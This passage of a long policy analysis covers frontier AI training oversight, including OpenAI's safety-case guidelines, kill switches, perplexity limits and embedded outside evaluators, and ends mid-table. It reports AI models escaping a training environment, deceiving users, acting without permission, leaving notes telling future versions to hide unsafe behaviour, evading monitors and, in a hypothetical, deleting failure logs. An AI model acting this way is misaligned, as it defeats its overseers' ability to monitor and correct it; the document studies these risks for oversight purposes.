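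The next halt came in September, after a research model gained limited internet access during training. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October. Sources disagree on the incident's date. Singh, reporting for Reuters, gives 2 September. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* gives 20 September, as does *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 that cites OpenAI's November account.

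The later date is almost certainly correct. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed training 11 days after the pause began, and 11 days before 1 October is 20 September. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* also says that OpenAI announced the pause in late September.

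During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own AI agents search for ways out of the research environments, then fixed the weaknesses they found. It also decided to train frontier models without live internet access. Models now practise browsing on stored copies of web pages, according to The Hans India.

OpenAI reported that the agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This does not rule out routes that are hard to exploit or that the monitors would detect. The company described the restart in a post on 23 October, 22 days after training resumed. According to Singh, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, announced on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

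### The September guidelines as a procedure

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September, while the pause was still in force. The paper argues that developers should have to prepare structured safety documents, ideally full safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

In the hypothetical run, the developer's training team would write the safety case before the six weeks of reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. Someone else would then write a dissent as a pre-mortem, which assumes that the run has gone badly and explains how that might have happened. Because dissent would be a formal task, objections would not depend on an employee's willingness to interrupt a project that colleagues want to start.

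Several senior leaders would then review the case. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and reports that each should be able to veto the run. The leaders in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, and the company would consider this in their performance reviews.

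The newsletter writer thezvi welcomes the vetoes but would extend them to the board and members of the technical staff. Senior managers share many of the same pressures, particularly when a competitor has just released a better model. A researcher who works on the run every day might also know about a problem the managers have missed.

An approved run would still need monitoring. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected training should pause automatically. The team should also be able to return the run to an earlier state and trace any other use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading another model's work. Otherwise, the model's effects on other models could continue after the developer stopped the run.

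OpenAI had introduced a related rule in August. It aims for its monitoring system to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The September guideline covers the case in which nobody responds. The two rules work best together, because an employee could prevent the automatic pause by acknowledging an alert without knowing whether the danger was real.

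The guidelines also provide for auditor access, and for the company to investigate the causes of incidents and publish an account afterwards. Auditors could check whether staff had followed the procedure, for example by comparing the times of alerts and pauses, but they are not among the people who can veto a run.

### What a safety case must contain

The evidence covers alignment, containment and monitoring. For alignment, the developer has to show that training is unlikely to reward bad behaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes checks on training data by AI agents and people, and graders adjusted to penalise models that exploit flaws in a task. thezvi adds analysis of earlier runs and stress tests of the worst cases. The developer should also track whether the model recognises when it is being tested, and set thresholds at which results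 would block the run.

Automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, because training might then teach the model to hide warning signs that would otherwise appear there. Apollo Research shares this concern. Keeping the chain of thought from the graders makes it more useful to the people monitoring the run.

For containment, the safety case has to explain why the model is unlikely to leave its training environment. OpenAI recommends using checkpoints from frontier runs, after a safety analysis, to attack the environment, and repairing any weaknesses. The tests should include every service the model could reach during training. Using these checkpoints lets the developer test its defences against a model of roughly the right ability, since defences that held against an older model might fail against the new one.

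Monitoring has to catch as much dangerous behaviour as possible, even if this causes some false alarms. Developers should also store records of the agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter. These records would help investigators after an incident, and an outside assessor could use them to check the developer's account.

OpenAI applies the guidelines only to reinforcement learning, not to pretraining or later use of the model. A developer could therefore follow all of them and still need a separate review before giving the model to its staff.

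thezvi objects that an incident should count as soon as a model intends or attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. He is right that a blocked attempt is important evidence. If a model tried to escape 20 times and failed each time, the containment would have worked, but the case for its alignment would be much weaker. He also worries about listing risks one by one, which can leave out those that nobody has thought of.

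### Why a full case is still an aspiration

OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because, it says, new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of AI capability, which makes it hard to argue for a model's safety as rigorously as engineers do for an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

Proposals to apply safety cases to AI training are older than these guidelines. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and counted training and fine-tuning as development. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about deploying a system in a given context. Training does not fit this description easily, because a training run is meant to change the model, whereas an aircraft should keep the same design after approval. A safety case made at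 the start of a run has to cover every later version of the model, including versions with abilities the developer did not expect.

Long (2026), who is doing a PhD in safety assurance, argues in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that the steps in making a safety case also raise unsolved scientific questions when engineers apply them to highly capable AI. Engineers first draw a boundary around the system they control and treat everything outside it as the environment. They then argue that the system is safe in a stated range of conditions and, usually, when people use it as intended.

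OpenAI's incidents give some support to this view. A model that gets out of its training environment leaves the conditions that the safety case assumed. The developer could widen the safety case to include the public internet, but it would then have to cover systems the developer does not control. Training without live internet access makes the problem easier because the developer controls more of what the model can reach, but the safety case then depends heavily on the containment holding.

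An incomplete safety case can still be useful because the training team has to write down its assumptions, and a reviewer can reject a run if one of them is unsupported. But the developer may start to treat an approved case as proof of safety. It could reduce this risk by listing the claims it cannot yet support and setting a date or checkpoint for reviewing each one.

### Reviews between training, internal use and release

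By November, OpenAI had a wider system of reviews. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

The reviewers look for different protections at each stage. During research, OpenAI is least sure that the model will behave well, so it relies heavily on isolated environments and monitoring. Employees then use the model for practical work, which gives it more access to the company's systems and the internet, so isolation becomes less useful and the company depends more on the model's alignment and on controls over what it can do. The combined protections must be strong enough for the model's abilities and access before it can move to the next stage.

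This adds a check before internal use, which METR has asked for and many earlier rules lacked. However, OpenAI writes that its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The word "may" leaves open whether every decision goes to both. Under the 2025 framework, the company's leadership could also reject the advisory group's recommendations.

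A system called Control Room supports the reviews. It gives each job an identifier when a researcher starts it. The job must send this identifier with every request for model output, and Control Room refuses the request if someone has cancelled the job. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that research jobs in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. OpenAI therefore no longer just recommends a safety case for these jobs, though an approved case may still fall well short of the full version.

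Control Room can stop further output within 35 seconds of an instruction, but the people or monitors responsible may take much longer to give that instruction. If OpenAI used all the time its August rule allows, an hour could pass between the first sign of a serious problem and the stop. CIOL notes that the company has not disclosed how often it has used the system or how many false alarms have led to a stop.

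### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, when it was close to reaching the public. Internal tests had found that it was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it was more deceptive, as it did not always tell users truthfully what it had done. It also carried on with tasks without asking for permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. thezvi quotes the interview at length.

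The company said this was separate from the September pause, which concerned other models. It kept the base model and hoped to use it for further reinforcement learning, so the failed review stopped the release but not further development of the model. A licensing authority might have made the same distinction, perhaps by requiring a new safety case explaining why the next round of training would not produce the same faults.

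The decision is evidence that OpenAI will withhold a product that fails its tests. It is weaker evidence of how the company would treat a dangerous model that customers would like, because a model that misleads users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, and Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. OpenAI would have a much stronger commercial reason to release a model that was pleasant to use but showed faint signs of a hidden goal.

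### What the safeguards cost

OpenAI's clearest published figure is for monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers. In reinforcement learning, the 20% applies to the compute the model uses to attempt tasks, but not to the compute the developer then uses to update the weights. If attempts took up 70% of the compute in the invented run's six weeks of reinforcement learning, and the developer monitored all of them, monitoring would add 14% to that phase's compute. Without more chips, the phase would take about six days longer.

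OpenAI says the cost varies substantially between jobs, so the actual cost could be higher or lower. The rule first covered reinforcement learning and evaluations that used tools, for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. After 7 August the company extended it to all uses of Astra with tools.

OpenAI has described the other burdens only in general terms. It says that the new security standards required substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of this work was needed only once, since later runs can use the same secure environment, but every run needs monitoring. OpenAI also says that the new requirements slow its releases and that the September pause did real harm to its competitive position. The company has an interest in stressing what it gave up, but the paused jobs and the shelved model make the general claim believable.

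### A limit shared between companies

A company that bears these costs alone may lose ground to less careful rivals. In November, OpenAI responded to this problem by proposing limits that all frontier developers would share. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the technical argument on 22 November. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out two principles in *People must remain in control of the future*.

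The first principle is that AI's intelligence relative to people's should be limited, and that developers could raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman argue that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if they could not understand it. The second is that a developer should have to show it has sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

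OpenAI would place the thresholds mainly by using perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. For *N* tokens, if the model gave the token that actually came next a probability of *pᵢ* each time, then:

log-perplexity = −(log *p₁* + log *p₂* + … + log *p_N*) / *N*

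A lower number means better predictions. Perplexity reverses the logarithm. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* give the figures OpenAI released. These figures come from tests on the company's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. The middle column assumes natural logarithms.

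| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4, reliable step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Sharp gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| About 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Further major capabilities, which OpenAI expects but has not observed |

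Suppose developers agreed on a first limit of 0.72 for prediction error. On day 60 of the hypothetical pretraining run, the model's error is 0.77, and the developer forecasts that it will reach 0.72 on day 80. The developer then has 20 days to show that its safeguards are adequate, or it must stop the run at 0.72. This limit would be fairly practical, because developers can measure prediction error throughout pretraining and forecast it better than particular skills.

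Perplexity also reflects better pretraining methods, which a count of operations misses. Anthropic's 2023 policy similarly used prediction error to estimate effective compute. Accounting for better methods could soon matter more, since Pachocki expects AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027.

But the measure misses much of what happens after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. Reinforcement learning can do the same, and compute thresholds share this weakness. OpenAI's pauses and safety cases were mainly about reinforcement learning, so its proposal would have to rely heavily on its other tests.

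Comparisons between companies are also difficult, because companies use different training data and divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 76, a model that splits it into 100 tokens scores 0.76 per token, while one that splits it into 125 scores about 0.61. Dividing by the number of characters instead would correct for this, but not for one company having trained on more text like the test passage. Developers would need a common test set that nobody could train on, and somebody they all trusted to keep it.

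InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures because the figures come from private code. Publishing them was still useful because it gave competitors information that companies normally keep secret.

The most important parts of the proposal are undefined. OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be. It wants the criteria for passing that limit to focus on monitorability, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that his proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. According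 to InfoCom, the later post leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

A joint body could settle some of these questions. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form one by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), thezvi reports. OpenAI had argued in September that common standards could define good evidence and set minimum levels of rigour for safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

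The authority could, for example, write a common format for safety cases and keep the secret test set for perplexity. Reviewers could then compare companies' cases, and companies would find it harder to choose only the tests they expected to pass. But to decide whether training runs may continue, the authority would also need access to those runs and a way to penalise members that ignored its decisions. Companies that weren't members could continue training without its approval unless a law required them to follow its standards.

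The body's founders would also be among the companies it judged. Independent members could reduce this conflict of interest, but the companies might still control its budget or access. Competition law could also be an obstacle, because an agreement between rivals to slow down can look like a cartel. thezvi thinks this obstacle disappears if companies act in response to a law or a lawsuit.

### The developer as judge of its own case

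OpenAI's procedure has several checks, all of them internal. Its staff write the safety case and the dissent, its leaders hold the vetoes, and the company decides whether the evidence is good enough to resume after a pause. The vetoes only help if at least one leader is willing to use them when the company is under pressure.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, wrote after leaving that the company was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" as it moved from launch to launch. He called for several layers of protection and slow planning, as at a nuclear plant or a busy airport, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. His criticism mainly concerns releases, but a company rushing to launch a model has the same reason to hurry its training.

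Outsiders also bear part of the risk. Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, complains that OpenAI seems to assume its reinforcement learning must go ahead and then tries to limit the incidents. He thinks the company should start by guaranteeing that training will not interfere with other organisations, and that any difficulty in doing so is its own problem. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties have approved its safeguards. If the court agreed, the requirement for outside approval would apply to only one company, while OpenAI says it should be a policy for the whole industry.

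The best defence of OpenAI's approach is that the developer knows its run better than anyone else. Its staff understand the data, can read the monitoring records as they arrive, and can stop a job within minutes, while an outside board might need weeks to understand the same evidence. The head of safety can also see secrets that the company would hesitate to show an inspector. The pauses partly support this defence, since OpenAI stopped valuable work when no licensing authority could have ordered it to.

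This is a strong argument for letting the developer write the case and make emergency stops, but a weaker one for letting it decide whether to resume, because that decision can usually wait. The September pause lasted 11 days, long enough for a prepared outside reviewer to examine the main claims before training restarted. The vulnerabilities that METR and Redwood Research reported in October suggest that such a reviewer could find problems the company had missed.

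OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose first work is meant to complement its safety cases, thezvi reports. Altman and Brockman also complain that OpenAI makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Other companies and the public have the same difficulty with OpenAI. If it published each safety case along with any dissent, after removing dangerous details and trade secrets, they could judge the reasoning themselves.

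## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. He made the promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. Embedded evaluators were the first step in his plan, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge for his company that day and promised the evaluators employee-level access, thezvi reports.

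At the end of the month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that provides for independent evaluations. OpenAI described its part as "independent assessments of our safety controls", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The news agency RBC-Ukraine reports that the Accord gives no clear instructions for carrying out these reviews. A company could therefore comply while giving evaluators much less access than Altman had promised.

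### The argument over publication

Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic's position seemed to have softened by 8 October.

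Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It usually removed confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

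OpenAI had kept more control than this over an earlier pilot, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test its monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site and that their computers, supplied by OpenAI, never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the researchers had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive details from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so, so readers could not tell whether something important was missing.

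According to RBC-Ukraine, OpenAI also changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the Hugging Face incident and removed non-public information from it, though the researchers said the main conclusions stayed the same.

### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes their access as roughly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

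The six-person METR team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. According to Clubic, Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when they matter enough. The team's METR colleagues cannot see what it is doing, even if they work with Anthropic on other projects.

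Before this, METR had to rely more on what Anthropic chose to send. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR received a draft of an internal review, a version of the report that included five passages withheld from the public, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. An embedded team can look through internal records for problems it would not have known to ask about.

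METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

This is the highest of three tiers of access, and METR is the only evaluator to have reached it. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the other two. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second tier get more information, can publish without approval, and have the same right as METR to dispute redactions.

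SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic let it publish a pilot review of the previous report. But if the new review never appeared, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had blocked it or SecureBio had not finished. Anthropic lists freedom to publish as one of the four conditions for evaluating frontier models, along with expertise, independence and sufficient access, so by its own standard a first-tier review is only a partial evaluation.

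For Anthropic, sufficient access includes information about how it trained its models. METR could therefore look into a training run, and the six might learn of a worrying result while the run was still under way. But Anthropic's announcement concerns general access to the company, and the reported terms do not require Anthropic to give METR checkpoints at set stages of a run.

### OpenAI's four agreements

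OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It had worked with outside testers for years. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes their task as confirming its safety claims or providing more evidence for them. A year later, according to ITPro, OpenAI also wanted assessors to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", and would give them "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers to do so.

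Apollo's part resembles the assessment of training runs that it proposed in July. Six of its staff will work at OpenAI for four months to test Apollo's four claims about subversion. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that they can question intermediate checkpoints and see the results of reinforcement learning runs, including the model's available reasoning and the rewards it received.

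While training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI discovered that the model had begun leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An assessor with access to the rewards could check whether attempts that included such notes had scored well. If they had, training might have encouraged the notes, and the developer would need to correct the scoring as well as the model.

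Apollo is allowed to examine only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI. If the agreed period began after a model had started leaving such notes, Apollo could see that the model left them but miss how the behaviour began. OpenAI can also withhold information for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed not to withhold anything merely because it was unfavourable.

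Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, and Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions. A stricter rule applies to conversations with employees. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

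Transluce will spend six weeks examining whether the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training are good enough and broad enough. It will see safety case documents and test results, but it cannot publish findings about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations also plan a second assessment, of how test results affect decisions to release a model, which would take about eight weeks in early 2027.

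Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It will help OpenAI monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. This could catch a problem during a run, but the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

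### METR and OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run

METR's agreement with OpenAI comes closest to outside testing at intermediate checkpoints. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, looking for misaligned behaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It will have three kinds of evidence:

- relevant checkpoints, which it can question;
- rollouts, the records of what the model did when it attempted tasks in training or in tests;
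- the records kept by OpenAI's monitors for misalignment.

Suppose METR applied this to the six weeks of reinforcement learning in the hypothetical run and found a rollout from day 25 in which the model failed a task and deleted the log that would have shown the failure. METR could search earlier rollouts to find out when this began, and check whether the monitors flagged the deletion. It could then give new tasks to checkpoints from days 15, 25 and 35 and see which ones delete their logs.

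If the day 35 checkpoint still deleted logs in unfamiliar situations after the deletions had disappeared from the rollouts, training would have hidden the problem without removing it, as Apollo fears. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes, among the questions outsiders should study, whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment.

Rare behaviour is hard to find by reading rollouts at random. If the model deleted a log in one rollout out of 100,000, a person who read 3,000 rollouts would have only a 3% chance of seeing a case. For a 95% chance, METR would have to examine about 300,000. METR will almost certainly need automated searches, which also make mistakes.

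Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' reports often missed key details or were wrong. A person can check the rollouts an agent flags, but this does not reveal the ones it overlooked.

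METR can also use its searches to test OpenAI's monitors. If it found 50 deletions and the monitors had flagged 30 of them, that would suggest the monitors catch about 60% of such cases, though the true figure would be lower if both methods tend to miss the same ones. The monitors' records may not be enough on their own, since the summer pilot uncovered a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

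Within the chosen run, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own searches and experiments, so it has more freedom than Apollo. But OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment that METR had proposed. Under that proposal, METR would analyse incidents inside the company, test whether internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught, and measure how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

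The agreement covers only some of the first part. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, could help with the question about undetected harm, but the two sides had not settled its scope as of November. Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, calls the agreed work "extremely narrow". Concentrating on one run gives METR a chance to study it thoroughly, but a smaller run in a poorly isolated environment could be more dangerous than the largest one. The model that gained internet access in September and led OpenAI to pause training was a research model.

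The words "to date" suggest that much or all of the run had already happened when OpenAI signed the agreement. If so, METR would be studying the history of the run, and its findings could affect how OpenAI uses the model or trains the next one. To let METR's work determine whether a run continues, OpenAI would have to hand over checkpoints on fixed dates, agree beforehand which findings would stop training, and wait for METR's answer. The reported terms include none of these commitments.

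### No power to stop a run

No reported term at Anthropic or OpenAI lets an outside evaluator delay or stop training. The arrangements differ mainly in how much the evaluators can see, how freely they can choose what to study, and what they can tell the public.

| Evaluator | Length | Choice of questions | Evidence about training | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | No end date reported | METR decides | Internal records and tools, but not model architecture | No veto, and METR can dispute redactions publicly |
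| METR at OpenAI | Not reported | METR decides, within one run | Checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records | Detailed terms not reported |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Agreed with OpenAI | Checkpoints, training data, rewards and intervention records | Two reports, with possible redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with about eight more planned | Agreed with OpenAI | Alignment tests after training, and safety case documents | Nothing about models used only internally |
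| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not reported | Focused on monitoring and correcting training | Models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI, with some findings published |

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner who finds a problem works for an authority that can order the bank to change its behaviour, while METR can only warn Anthropic and later the public.

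A warning could still stop a run if the company's staff took it seriously. Suppose METR's team at Anthropic discovered on day 20 of the hypothetical reinforcement learning phase that training was rewarding deception. The team could tell the people in charge that day, and they could pause the run within hours. If they refused, METR would have to write up its evidence and settle any redactions before publishing, and the remaining 22 days of training might pass first. The threat of publication is therefore more useful against a company that keeps ignoring warnings than against one that makes a single bad decision.

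If OpenAI's assessors are studying past records, they have even less influence over a training run in progress. Under the company's guidelines, only its own leaders have veto power.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Critics found OpenAI's agreements much weaker than Altman's pledge. thezvi points out that all four agreements are short pilots, that the assessors cannot read the company's Slack messages and that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four involves checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. He still welcomes the work because OpenAI allowed it voluntarily and it could lead to broader access.

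Mother Jones also objects that OpenAI set different terms for each assessor and, in many cases, approves who is on their teams. The article discloses that the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the terms published by OpenAI and the assessors support the article's main point.

The limit on conversations may be the most serious. Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which draws on reporting by NPR, says that assessors can have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. For example, an engineer might know that staff routinely ignore a certain alert, which would be hard to learn from a formal document.

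OpenAI responded that the industry has no established standards for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. This helps if assessors know whom to ask for, but an employee with a concern may not want managers to learn about the meeting.

Some of the strongest criticism came from people who had worked at OpenAI. Tomek Korbak, who was the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, wrote that the programme treats auditors as contractors hired for specific tasks. Mikita Balesni described watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", because Altman had already promised employee-like access.

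According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately while collaborating with outsiders. All three saw the new agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, he worries that they could discourage other employees from speaking openly to assessors.

The critics are right that selected access for a few weeks or months is not employee-level access. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes much closer to what both chief executives described. But OpenAI's agreements specify evidence about training that it will provide, including checkpoints and rollouts. For judging a training run, a firm promise of that evidence could be more useful than employee-level access. The best arrangement would combine that access with guaranteed evidence, so that evaluators could follow an unexpected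 finding into other parts of the company.

### Six people and a very large company

Six evaluators may be too few to make full use of employee-level access. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable.

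Anthropic searched 141,000 transcripts after the summer's incidents. At five minutes each, six people working full time would need almost a year to read that many. The METR team will have to rely on samples and AI tools, and choose a few subjects to study closely. That is enough to find serious problems, but finding none would not show that the rest of the company was safe.

John Strand, who owns another security firm, was much more positive, calling the arrangement "the best news I've seen all week." He argued that models going out of control are a business risk, so oversight also helps the company survive. That gives companies a reason to invite evaluators, but they may still not accept one who wants to stop a profitable project.

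The companies also choose who evaluates them. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. But METR could not do this work without the access and free use of models that the companies provide. A company that disliked a report could decline to renew the arrangement or invite a more lenient evaluator next time.

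According to RBC-Ukraine, more than 200 scientists and researchers have signed an open letter asking for fully independent reviews, broad access and protection for auditors against company retaliation. Under the present agreements, evaluators' access depends on the company's willingness to continue. A law could let a public body assign evaluators and require companies to admit them, so that evaluators could publish criticism without losing their access.

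### Trade secrets and security

The companies' main argument for limiting access is that evaluators could take valuable information to rivals. Both companies may soon go public at valuations of a trillion dollars or more, and a competitor could benefit greatly from learning how either trains its models. Anthropic adds that some details of its safety work could help people misuse AI.

Thieves can also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. It believes they obtained no sensitive information in either incident. Company laptops and escorted visits reduce this risk.

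Evaluators can still remember what they have read. The Indian Express describes two measures that the companies and evaluators discussed in October. Company employees could watch evaluators as they worked, or evaluators embedded at one company could agree not to work at another at the same time.

Both measures would make the evaluations worse in some ways. Employees would probably speak less freely with a company observer in the room, and METR had proposed on 14 October that developers allow private interviews with staff. Barring one person from working at two companies would be manageable, but barring a whole organisation would be much more harmful because so few are qualified. Anthropic's rule that METR's embedded team must keep its work from METR colleagues addresses the same risk and still lets METR work with OpenAI. But the rule also prevents METR from comparing what its teams find at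 the two companies.

The hardest cases arise when a trade secret is also evidence about safety. Suppose a developer changed a model's architecture so that it could do more of its reasoning internally and write less of it down. The change might be commercially valuable, but it would also make the model harder to monitor. An evaluator who could not see the architecture might notice that the written reasoning had become shorter but not understand why. Anthropic has promised to share such details when the stakes justify it, which could solve this problem, but Anthropic decides whether the stakes are high enough.

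### First results

By 23 November, METR had not listed any publication as resulting from its new embedded work at either company. Since the announcement, it had published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings on 20 October and one on automated research on 5 November. But it had been reviewing Anthropic's reports this way since October 2025, well before its staff started working inside the company.

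Apollo did not announce a start date for its four months at OpenAI. If the four months began in late November, they would end in late March 2027. Transluce's six weeks could produce results sooner, but only results about publicly released models could be made public.

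## How the cases compare, and what testing costs in delay

Nine schemes for checking frontier AI answer the six questions about oversight in different ways.

| Case | Who decides | When | Evidence | Outside access | Deadline | If the test is late or failed |
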